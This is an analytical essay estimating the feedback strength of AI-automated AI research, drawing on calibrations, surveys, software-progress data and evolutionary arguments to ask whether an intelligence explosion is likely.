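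Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. That would make the ratio of research to training computing power nine to one instead of one to three. The two figures may use different definitions, but the ratio for 2024 is uncertain enough that it is hard to treat it as constant over eleven years.

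The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power. Another method lowers it from above one to 0.89. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and propose better tests. Ideally, a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing power. This experiment would be cheaper with AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

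### Better experiments and smaller ones

More efficient algorithms don't automatically solve the compute shortage. Chan and colleagues point out that these algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training in the same proportion. A laboratory that doubles its efficiency can run twice as many experiments at last year's level of capability. But if it uses the gain to train a more capable model, each experiment at the new level takes as much compute as experiments did before the gain.

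One reply is that AI could choose its experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight AI research tasks. In each, a model proposed experiments, and a separate AI system wrote the code and ran them on a single chip for up to 40 hours of chip time. Every run used the same coding system, so differences between models came mainly from how they designed experiments and interpreted the results. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the baseline.

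Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the baseline (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This multiplier has doubled about every three months among leading models since December 2025. If the same happened in frontier research, better AI would substitute for additional chips. In the CES formula, the effective supply of experiments would grow along with AI labour, so k could stay high even if the two were complements.

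However, the models' final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The models' speed at reaching a given result is improving much faster than their final results. The tasks were also small and easy to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the multiplier of the two models they tested roughly halved, although four tasks were too few for statistical significance. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a newly invented component, but neither did any of the human submissions, so the tasks may reveal little about either group's ability to invent.

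AI could also save computing power by predicting results instead of running every experiment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes an early study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

Another reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale carried over reliably, the same chips could run 1,000 times as many experiments. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed factor of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. It raises the limit only once, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small tests to keep raising it.

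Small tests can also understate the value of the best ideas. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture, using models with at most 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023's leading models, they estimate that the switch to early transformers made training about 350 times as efficient. A laboratory that could afford only small tests would have seen that the transformer was a useful improvement, but not how important it would become.

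Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total efficiency gain of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023 at small scale, but 3,360-fold at the scale of 2023's leading models. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the larger gain comes from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The large figures are less certain because they are extrapolated from tiny models over several orders of magnitude of computing power. The experiments also didn't compare datasets or cover methods introduced after 2023.

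A laboratory short of chips could concentrate on improvements that work at any scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that such improvements helped models of every size tested, while those that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse. But the most influential advances tended to depend on scale. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, improvements that worked equally well at any scale added up to less than a tenfold gain, so a laboratory limited to them would have missed most of the progress.

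### Training computing power, data and time

The dependence on scale also affects r. Suppose a new kind of transformer is twice as efficient as an ordinary one at every scale. Its advantage over an LSTM still grows as laboratories use more computing power. According to Gundlach and colleagues, it grows by about 63 percent a year if computing power increases at its past rate. Measured against the LSTM, algorithms seem to keep improving even though nobody has discovered anything new. If computing power stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too. Chan and colleagues note that estimates of r from a period of rapid growth in computing power may therefore be too high for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips. Estimates of k would then be too high in the same proportion.

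A shortage of data would weaken a different part of the loop, the step from better algorithms to more capable AI. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, laboratories already get around this limit by having models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research shares some of this advantage because AI agents can often test a change quickly. In fields such as biology, real-world feedback may be slower, noisier and more expensive.

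Training time slows progress but, like a delay in spillovers between laboratories, doesn't by itself push k below one. A training run can take three months or more, and additional AI researchers can't simply divide it among themselves. Laboratories can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though it isn't clear how far that can go.

### Faster algorithms without broader progress

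In algorithm research, k can exceed one even if AI's usefulness elsewhere doesn't accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into algorithmic efficiency, so only they count toward k. Broad capabilities benefit from better algorithms, but the benefit can shrink as algorithms improve.

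Suppose k is 1.2 and β is 0.5, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises its growth rate by about 7 percent. Suppose also that after each doubling, a further one percent gain in efficiency improves broad capabilities by 10 percent less than it did before. After ten doublings, algorithmic efficiency is growing twice as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing about 30 percent more slowly.

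This could happen if today's methods were enough for AI to surpass people at optimising algorithms, but a lack of suitable data held it back in other practical work. Cunningham and colleagues say that separating the two kinds of capability so cleanly is a strong simplification. Narrow progress would probably extend to much of mathematics and coding, where answers are also easy to check. It would then affect the economy, though very unevenly, and might eventually spread to tasks that are harder to verify.

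Conversely, the narrow loop could depend on broad judgement. If finding the next important architecture takes judgement that AI doesn't gain by optimising code, the loop will run out of improvements it can make, and the acceleration will be temporary.

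## What do estimates say about k in AI research today?

Figures that Cunningham and colleagues published in September 2026 imply that k is about 0.6 in AI research today, but other plausible inputs to the same calculation give values from below 0.1 to about 1.2. Most of the disagreement is over how fast AI laboratories' algorithms improve and how much more research the laboratories get done when a better model arrives. Laboratories could measure both but rarely publish the results.

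k is the returns to research, r, multiplied by AI's weight in research, s, so estimating k requires estimates of both. Economists have estimated r in many fields, using decades of data. Estimates of s are newer and much weaker.

### Returns to research outside AI

The best-known estimates of r come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). For the United States as a whole, they compared productivity with the number of researchers, which they calculated by dividing spending on intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reexamines this data. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27, close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues reported. If AI research had returns this low, k would stay near 0.3 even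 after full automation.

But the American data can't show that hiring researchers raised productivity at all. Research input and productivity both rose so steadily that Erdil and colleagues couldn't reject, at the usual 5 percent level, the hypothesis that research input had no effect. An r of about 0.3 is reasonable only if one already believes that researchers drive productivity growth.

Returns also differ widely between fields. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites estimates by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative research spending halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. The report warns that these figures may be somewhat too high, but they show that r can be far above one in a field where ideas are getting harder to find. With λ = 1, an r of 5 corresponds to a β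 of 0.2, which is small but positive.

According to the blog post *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas more recently fitted a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This finding makes an intelligence explosion less likely but doesn't by itself put r or k below one.

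### Returns to research in software

Software is a closer comparison. The most detailed data Erdil and colleagues had came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured how much less computation newer versions needed to play equally well, and used the number of tests the project ran per day as their measure of research input. Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and testing by 23 percent, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the Jones equation to the whole series, they got an r of 0.83, about a third of that.

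The quick method failed because it assumes steady growth, and Stockfish's progress jumped suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. With an r of 0.83, testing that grows by 23 percent a year would eventually support efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year, so the 55 percent pace could not have lasted. The fitted value is also uncertain, because people may run more tests when they already have promising ideas. Part of the apparent effect of testing on progress would then be the effect of expected progress on testing.

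For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They counted the people who had published papers in each field and used Bayesian inference, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the data. Their starting range for r was about 0.03 to 37.5.

| Field | Research input | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1948–2014 | Researchers | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, assuming research has a positive effect |
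| Computer chess, 2013–2024 | Tests per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logic problems, 1997–2018 | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

Each range in the last four rows contains 90 percent of the probability. Most of the central values are above one, but only the range for logic problem solvers is entirely above one.

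These numbers measure what research effort returned when people supplied nearly all of it, before AI agents wrote much code. They leave out AI's contribution to its own improvement, so none of them is a k. They also leave out the growth of computing power. Suppose the number of authors in a field doubles every year while its algorithms go through 1.4 doublings, so r appears to be 1.4. If computing power for experiments has a weight of one half in research effort and doubles twice a year, research effort goes through 1.5 doublings a year, and r is 0.93.

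Later work often reuses these estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes an r of 1.25 for software from Erdil and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) that their paper and the earlier Forethought report both rely heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and others. So when several reports give an r slightly above one, their results aren't independent evidence for that value.

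### From software to a fully automated laboratory

Forethought adjusts the software estimates to predict what would happen if AI did all of its own research. It starts with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, which it considers the most relevant field in the table. That figure covers only training efficiency. Fine-tuning, better tools around a model and methods that let it run faster might double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency gains could plausibly double it again. Forethought's best guess is therefore an r between about 1 and 4.

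All of that progress happened while computing power was growing quickly. With hardware fixed, researchers would run fewer and smaller experiments, and they would no longer get the easy discoveries that came with each increase in scale. Forethought therefore lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2. The lower values apply if progress needs large experiments, and the higher ones apply if methods that need little computing power, such as better prompting, can produce large gains.

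Full automation makes s equal to one in Forethought's model, so this range also applies to k. If k is 0.5, each doubling of software takes twice as long as the last, and if k is 2, it takes about 30 percent less time. The range is too wide to determine whether doublings will slow down or speed up. It also depends on judgement at each step, since Forethought had no measurements showing how far to adjust the original 1.4.

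### The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues

Cunningham and colleagues study AI research as it is now, while people still do much of the work. Their calibration combines three numbers and covers the core research loop, but not the slower loops through revenue and economic growth.

The first is r. A 2024 estimate by Ho and others has algorithmic efficiency tripling every year. Research staff and computing power for experiments have each grown about threefold a year as well. If every input triples, research effort triples whatever the weights, so one tripling of effort has gone with one tripling of efficiency:

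r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

Next, they estimate the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across AI models, each doubling of training compute is associated with an index score about 4.5 points higher. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. To turn points into percentages, they define capability as the exponential of the index, so a 1 percent increase in algorithmic efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 percent.

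The remaining number is the effect of capability on research effort. For k to reach one, the product of all three numbers has to be one. The missing number must therefore be at least

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.15,

or about 15 percent more research effort for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration if replacing the older model with the newer one made its research 15 percent more productive.

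Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with their figure of about 9 percent per point, which comes from spreading the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey over 16 points. They don't state a value for k, but it follows from their numbers:

k = 1 × 6.5 × (ln 4 / 16) = 0.56.

Dividing the rounded 9 percent by the rounded 15 percent gives a k of 0.6. Over the whole period, at 4.5 points per doubling, 16 points correspond to a nearly twelvefold rise in algorithmic efficiency. A k of one would have required research to become nearly twelve times as productive too, but Anthropic's staff reported a factor of four.

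The units of the index don't affect the estimate of k. If Epoch AI gave every model twice as many points, an efficiency gain would add twice as many points, but each point would raise productivity by half as much. The two effects cancel, as long as the points gained and the productivity gain per point are measured on the same index.

With k at 0.56, the loop would eventually speed up algorithmic progress to about 2.3 times the rate from outside inputs alone, or 2.5 times with k rounded to 0.6. In their research note for METR, two members of the team called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

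### Changing the pace of algorithmic progress

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely, and a higher estimate gives a higher r. The table changes only the rate of improvement and keeps the rest of the calibration the same. Cunningham and colleagues cite all five rates, and r and k are calculated from them.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | k |
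|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining, small scale | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining, frontier scale | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.10 | 1.18 |

Even the threefold estimate is uncertain. Forethought reports it as one doubling about every eight months, based on models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. k would be 0.85 with a doubling time of 5 months and 0.30 with one of 14 months.

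The tenfold estimate is the only one that puts k above one, but it doesn't fit well with the rest of the calibration. Training compute has been growing at least fourfold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also grew tenfold a year, and each doubling of either added 4.5 points, the index would rise by about 24 points a year. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but came out more than a year later, so the actual rise was less than 16 points a year. The tenfold estimate could still be right if each doubling added no more than about 3 points, but better algorithms would then raise capability by less, and k would be at most about 0.8. Anthropic's training compute may have grown more slowly than the general trend. That would weaken the objection but not remove it, because a tenfold gain in efficiency alone would add 15 points a year.

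The 4.5-point estimate may also be too high, which would lower k. Newer models usually have both more training compute and better algorithms. If the data don't fully separate the two, the estimate includes some of the gain from better algorithms and overstates the effect of doubling compute. With 3.5 points per doubling, k would be 0.44. The 4.5-point estimate also assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict.

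### Changing the growth of research effort

Faster growth in research effort lowers k, because it means laboratories used more of it to make the same progress. If research effort grew fivefold a year instead of threefold, r would fall to 0.68 and k to 0.38. If it only doubled each year, r would be 1.58 and k 0.89.

Cunningham and colleagues take their rate of algorithmic progress from a study of models up to 2023, but their figures for staff growth begin in 2022 or 2023. If research effort grew more slowly in earlier years, the true r for the period of the study was above one.

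With more recent data, the calibration would have the opposite problem. It would overstate r and k because it ignores the computing power used to run AI systems that do research. This input was probably small until coding agents arrived, and it has grown quickly since. If it made up 5 percent of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year while the other inputs tripled, research effort would grow about 3.6-fold, which would lower r to 0.86 and k to 0.49.

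But part of that fall would be misleading. Dividing one growth rate by another works only during steady growth, and algorithmic progress takes time to catch up with a sudden increase in effort. An estimate made during such a surge would include all of the new effort but leave out much of the progress it will eventually produce. The same shortcut made the estimate of r for Stockfish almost three times too high, but here it would make the estimate too low.

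### Changing the uplift

The fourfold gain is the weakest number in the calibration because it is probably too high and covers only people's own productivity. The table compares it with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times from METR's survey of technical workers, assuming in each case that the gain built up over the same 16 points.

| Reported gain in productivity | k if the gain applies to all research effort | k if it applies only to labour with a weight of one third |
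|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The right-hand column matches the survey questions more closely, so 0.56 is better read as a high estimate of the average k since early 2025 than as a central one. If r is 1 and the uplift applies only to labour, even a tenfold productivity gain over those 16 points would have given a k of 0.31.

But today's k could be well above the average. If Anthropic's researchers were only 1.5 times as productive halfway through the 16 points, and the gain applies to all research effort, k was 0.33 in the first half of the period and 0.80 in the second. If they were only 1.15 times as productive at the midpoint, k in the second half was slightly above one. The calibration has no midpoint figure, so we can't tell from the average whether the loop has recently become strong enough to sustain itself.

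### Estimating AI's weight from spending

Besides surveys, Cunningham and colleagues propose estimating how strongly research responds to better AI from the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems as researchers. In a laboratory that spends efficiently, this share equals AI labour's weight in research effort.

Calculating k also requires an estimate of how much additional AI labour an improvement in AI capability is equivalent to. Cunningham and colleagues derive this from a 2023 study of when a developer can make up for less training by letting a model do more computation on each task. The study implies that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. Multiplying this by the 6.5 from the calibration shows that one percent more algorithmic efficiency is equivalent to about 1 to 2 percent more AI labour. With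 r at 1, k is therefore about one to two times AI labour's share of spending.

If AI labour takes 10 percent of research spending, k is between 0.1 and 0.2, rising to between 0.3 and 0.6 if it takes 30 percent. To match the 0.56 from the survey, a laboratory would have to spend between 29 and 58 percent of its research budget on running AI researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this share, but they assume in their calibration that it is still low compared with what laboratories spend on staff and experiments. If they are right, the spending method points to a k well below 0.56. The two methods could give different results because the fourfold uplift is exaggerated, or because it covers only labour. Laboratories also may not have adjusted their budgets yet to what AI can do, in which case the share understates AI's value. The exchange rate between better AI and more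 AI may also be out of date, since it combines two studies that tested older models on different tasks.

A test by METR gives some idea of what extra AI labour achieves. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each one percent speed-up had cost about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This is consistent with agents soon using up the easy discoveries and then gaining little from further searching. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and a more capable model might level off much later. To estimate s, which depends on what better AI adds, we would need to repeat the test with successive models.

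### Do other readings fit a k of 0.6?

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he says the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. If his measure of strength is proportional to k, then k is roughly 0.1 to 0.2. The calibration implies the loop needs to be only 1.8 times as strong.

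Correcting the calibration for labour's weight nearly closes the gap. If the fourfold uplift applies only to labour, k is 0.19. The spending method gives a similar value if AI labour takes about a tenth of research budgets. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data is needed.

Naam also argues that AI progress shows no sign yet of accelerating. This is weaker evidence against a k of 0.6 than it may seem. Suppose k rose from zero to 0.56 overnight, with λ and β both equal to 1 and outside inputs still growing fast enough to triple algorithmic efficiency every year. Algorithmic progress would be 1.6 times as fast after one year and twice as fast after two. But capability also depends on training compute, which the loop doesn't speed up. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the capabilities index would rise only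 25 percent faster after one year and 42 percent faster after two. The loop has actually strengthened gradually, so the change so far should be smaller still, and it could easily be missed with only a few new models a year to measure.

The evidence for an acceleration also depends on the index. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model looked like six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and more tasks that an AI carries out as an agent, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's version because coding and agentic skills matter more for AI research.

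A tripling of the pace is much more than a k of 0.56 would produce so soon. But two months between models is a very short period, and a single release can be unusually good. The pace could also jump because a laboratory suddenly used far more AI labour, which raises research effort without requiring a high k.

The same distinction applies to a METR report on Anthropic that *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR relied on Anthropic's own index and on unpublished data. Even if the guess is right, it doesn't mean k is 0.8. Suppose progress on an index speeds up from 10 points a year to 15, and AI accounts for four of the extra five points. Some of those four points may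 come from chips the company bought to run more copies of the AI. To find k, METR would have to separate the effect of better AI from the effect of running more copies.

Forecasts provide less direct evidence about k. In a METR pilot study published in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave it 20 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) gave it 8 percent. A constant k of 0.56 would eventually make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast, but with training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow only about 1.5 times as fast. The forecasts are therefore consistent with a k of 0.56, but they are equally consistent with a k of 0.1, and they predate the 2026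 evidence.

Together, these readings suggest that k has been below 0.6 since early 2025, perhaps between 0.1 and 0.6, though they don't rule out 0.6 itself. They are much weaker evidence about the most recent months, when k may have been rising.

### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data they believe AI companies could feasibly release. The most useful figures would replace the inputs that most affect estimates of k.

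- **Training compute for models released since 2024.** Outsiders currently have to guess it. With the true figures they could work out how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and the existing estimates of that rate put k anywhere from 0.2 to 1.2. Measurements at several scales would also show how much of the progress depends on ever-larger training runs.
- **Research spending, divided into staff, experiments and AI labour.** The division would give the weight of each input. AI labour's share would also allow an estimate of k that doesn't depend on asking employees how productive they feel.
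- **The growth of each input.** Total headcount is a poor substitute for the number of researchers, so companies would need to separate researchers from engineers and other staff. Total spending would help only if a company also published an index of what it pays, because the price of computing power falls quickly while wages don't.
- **AI's contribution to research.** Companies could report what share of their technical advances AI produced and how well it performs on real training problems. Randomised trials of successive models would come closest to measuring s.

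How often companies report uplift matters as much as how detailed the reports are. A single report would leave the same gap as the fourfold figure does now. If a company reported uplift with every new model, along with the model's score on a public index, readers could see whether the gain per point is rising towards 15 percent.

A group that includes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark has called for governments to require such reports, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The reports would cover the share of research that is automated, the pace of progress, how companies divide their research spending, and how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. The pace of progress and the division of spending could be used directly to estimate k. The automated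 share would be harder to use, because a share of tasks doesn't measure s.

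## What does k settle in the intelligence-explosion debate?

A k below one today does little to settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because people on both sides largely accept it. They disagree about what k will be once AI does most or all of the research. The case for an explosion depends on k rising above one and staying there long enough to matter, while sceptics need it to stay below one. Fast progress and serious danger are possible without an explosion.

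### The sceptical argument

The sceptical argument has three premises:

1. k is below one today.
2. k will stay below one.
3. If k stays below one, there will be no intelligence explosion.

Current estimates support the claim that k is below one today, though they can't exclude a recent rise. Even Chan and colleagues, who take the possibility of an explosion seriously, write that the productivity gains from automating AI research haven't reached the threshold for one. They add that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

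Whether a k below one rules out an intelligence explosion depends on what "explosion" means. If it means self-sustaining acceleration, a k below one does rule it out. But Chan and colleagues describe an explosion as AI compressing years of advances into months or less, and a laboratory that suddenly automated all its research might do that with a k of 0.7. In the earlier illustration, such a laboratory makes three years' progress in about six months before slowing down. However, Chan and colleagues say in a note that an explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration, which would exclude this case.

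Most of the argument therefore rests on the claim that k will stay below one.

### Why k might stay below one

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against rapid, sustained self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. Two of his reasons bear directly on k: good ideas get harder to find, and bottlenecks can hold up a whole process even when most of its parts are improving.

Rising research difficulty and bottlenecks are both reasons to expect a lower k, but neither shows that k must stay below one. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, every doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes further progress harder, yet r is 1.4, which is above one. Bottlenecks can end an acceleration after it has begun. Thorstad's case is therefore stronger against an acceleration that lasts through many orders of magnitude than against one that lasts a year or two.

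Sceptics also point to other feedback loops. Good teachers train new teachers, companies invest their profits in research that raises profits, and better chips run better software for designing chips. None of these loops has led to runaway growth. AI might reach its own limit near the human level, where people can no longer easily write examples for it to learn from.

This comparison shows that an explosion isn't inevitable, which is all that some sceptics claim, but it doesn't rule one out. Chan and colleagues note that AI could take over more of the work than earlier technologies did. A faster chip helps engineers design the next one, but the engineers still do most of the thinking. If AI replaces them in one task after another, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the research.

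In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes obstacles in building language models. He says an intelligence explosion needs a loop in which models improve models, each improvement leads to a bigger one, and the process doesn't lose efficiency as it continues. He expects AI to become central to AI development, but he thinks friction will undermine all three conditions.

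One source of friction is that the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run many experiments to lower a model's error on a fixed test, but a model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once. Lambert thinks more than 90 percent of the challenge in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on text, is getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He also recalls that AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for model designs and settings, caused excitement while he was a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022 but never changed how he worked.

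Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running more agents. A researcher may gain a lot from directing three or four agents, but few people can make good use of 30 or 40, and fewer still could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose similar solutions. In the Jones equation, this duplication means a low λ. If λ were 0.3, a tenfold increase in research effort would only double the speed of progress.

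Lambert's last obstacle is organisational. People decide which projects get a laboratory's computing power, and they are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI systems working alone. He thinks this has only a minor effect on the pace.

These obstacles support the claim that k will stay below one, since they lower both λ and AI's weight in research. However, Lambert doesn't estimate either number. Some of the obstacles also depend on people directing the work. If AI learned to choose and assign research tasks, it would no longer matter that a person can't invent 300 of them. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon, but he has no measurements showing when.

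His forecast that progress will look "more linear than exponential" doesn't imply a particular k either because, as Chalmers noted, the shape of progress depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord's example is chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the standard Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky replies to the argument from diminishing returns with evidence from human evolution. Natural selection worked in much the same way throughout, and hominids' growing intelligence didn't make it work any faster. If intelligence had become much harder to improve, each further gain should have taken much longer than the last. Yudkowsky sees no sign of this in the fossil record, where brain size rose at a steady or slightly increasing pace.

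He also argues that sharply diminishing returns would have let other species catch up. While hominids were slowly evolving complex grammar, chimpanzees should have had time to evolve a simpler form of language. Instead, one species moved far ahead of the others.

A critic could answer that selection for intelligence grew stronger, because intelligence probably had a larger effect on who survived and reproduced as hominids did more with their brains. Brain size could then have kept rising even though each unit of selection had less effect.

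Yudkowsky's response uses a result from evolutionary biology. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction f has a probability of about 2f of spreading through the whole population, and the spread takes about 2 ln(N)/f generations in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, the probability is 6 percent and the spread takes 875 generations. If the advantage fell to 0.3 percent, the probability would be 0.6 percent and the spread would take 8,750 generations. So if the benefit of each mutation had fallen sharply, intelligence would have almost stopped evolving.

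He concedes that this argument has a gap, because it concerns gains in fitness, whereas an AI would need gains in thinking. If hominids strongly preferred the cleverest available mates, a tiny improvement in intelligence could have brought a large reproductive advantage.

Luck is another possible explanation, since we could only have evolved on a planet where intelligence evolved. Yudkowsky gives the example of people who have five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes more than five hours on average. The lucky few who open all five will have spent, on average, about the same time on each lock, even if some locks are ten times as hard as others. Similarly, if intelligence required several very improbable steps, we should expect them to be spread fairly evenly through Earth's history. One of those steps is therefore unlikely to have happened in the few million years between *Australopithecus*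 and *Homo sapiens*. An improbable step could have come earlier, but that wouldn't explain why the later ones went so smoothly.

Even if Yudkowsky is right about evolution, his evidence doesn't establish that k is above one. In the Jones equation, steady selection corresponds to a constant research effort. If intelligence rose by the same amount in every period, β was 1. With that β, if the improving minds do the research themselves (s = 1), k equals λ, which is below one if researchers duplicate any of each other's work. If intelligence instead rose with the square of time, β was 0.5, and a λ of 0.7 would give a k of 1.4. Whether k is above one therefore depends on how much the rise accelerated and how much of the acceleration came from stronger selection, and brain size is too rough a measure of intelligence for us to determine this.

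Different things may also be difficult for evolution and for engineers. Natural selection has produced freely rotating wheels only a handful of times, because a half-finished wheel is of little use to an animal. Engineers can imagine the whole wheel and then build it. Yudkowsky concludes that improving intelligence should be easier for engineers than it was for evolution, but the difficulty may not increase at the same rate for both. He describes a possible world where engineers need eighty years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. He would be astonished if that happened, since humans share most of their brain structure with chimpanzees, but he can't rule it out.

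The fossil record also ends at the human level, whereas an intelligence explosion would go far beyond it. Yudkowsky sees plenty of room for improvement above that level, noting that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. But we can't infer from this how much research the improvements would take.

### Extrapolating from human researchers

Yudkowsky also objects to forecasts based on past technological progress, because human brains stayed almost the same while the technology improved. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a chart that showed computing power growing at its historical pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky thought researchers with such powerful minds should be able to design new computers much faster.

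Yudkowsky supposes that human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers' minds ran on those computers, they would think twice as fast after the first doubling and finish the second in nine months. The third would take four and a half months, and computing speed would reach infinity after 36 months. He doesn't believe this prediction, but uses it to show that the historical trend depended on engineers who thought at a constant speed.

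His objection is a version of the Lucas critique in economics. Economists in the 1970s had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. But when the US central bank allowed more inflation in order to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the old relationship changed. Robert Lucas concluded that forecasters should model the causes of a pattern, because the pattern may not hold when those causes change.

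Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the debate over local and distributed takeoff, thinks it is too easy to invent causes that nobody can measure. He prefers to compare the future with similar past events. He estimated from the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry that another transition could make the economy double every week to every month. Yudkowsky replies that people choose different comparisons and get different answers. But he accepts that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and he claims only that Hanson's method will underestimate the speed of change.

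The objection works against anyone who simply extends a trend line, but it is weaker against the evidence that ideas get harder to find. The Jones equation already separates the amount of research from its difficulty, so it can represent faster researchers as a larger research effort. The historical data can't show how much progress would come from much better researchers, because companies and universities could only hire more people of roughly the same ability.

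The value of s, AI's weight in research, is also uncertain. It is usually assumed to equal 1 after full automation. Yudkowsky thinks better minds are worth more than additional ones, since no number of chimpanzees could replace a human scientist. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, s could be above 1. With r at 0.7, k would exceed 1 if s were greater than about 1.43.

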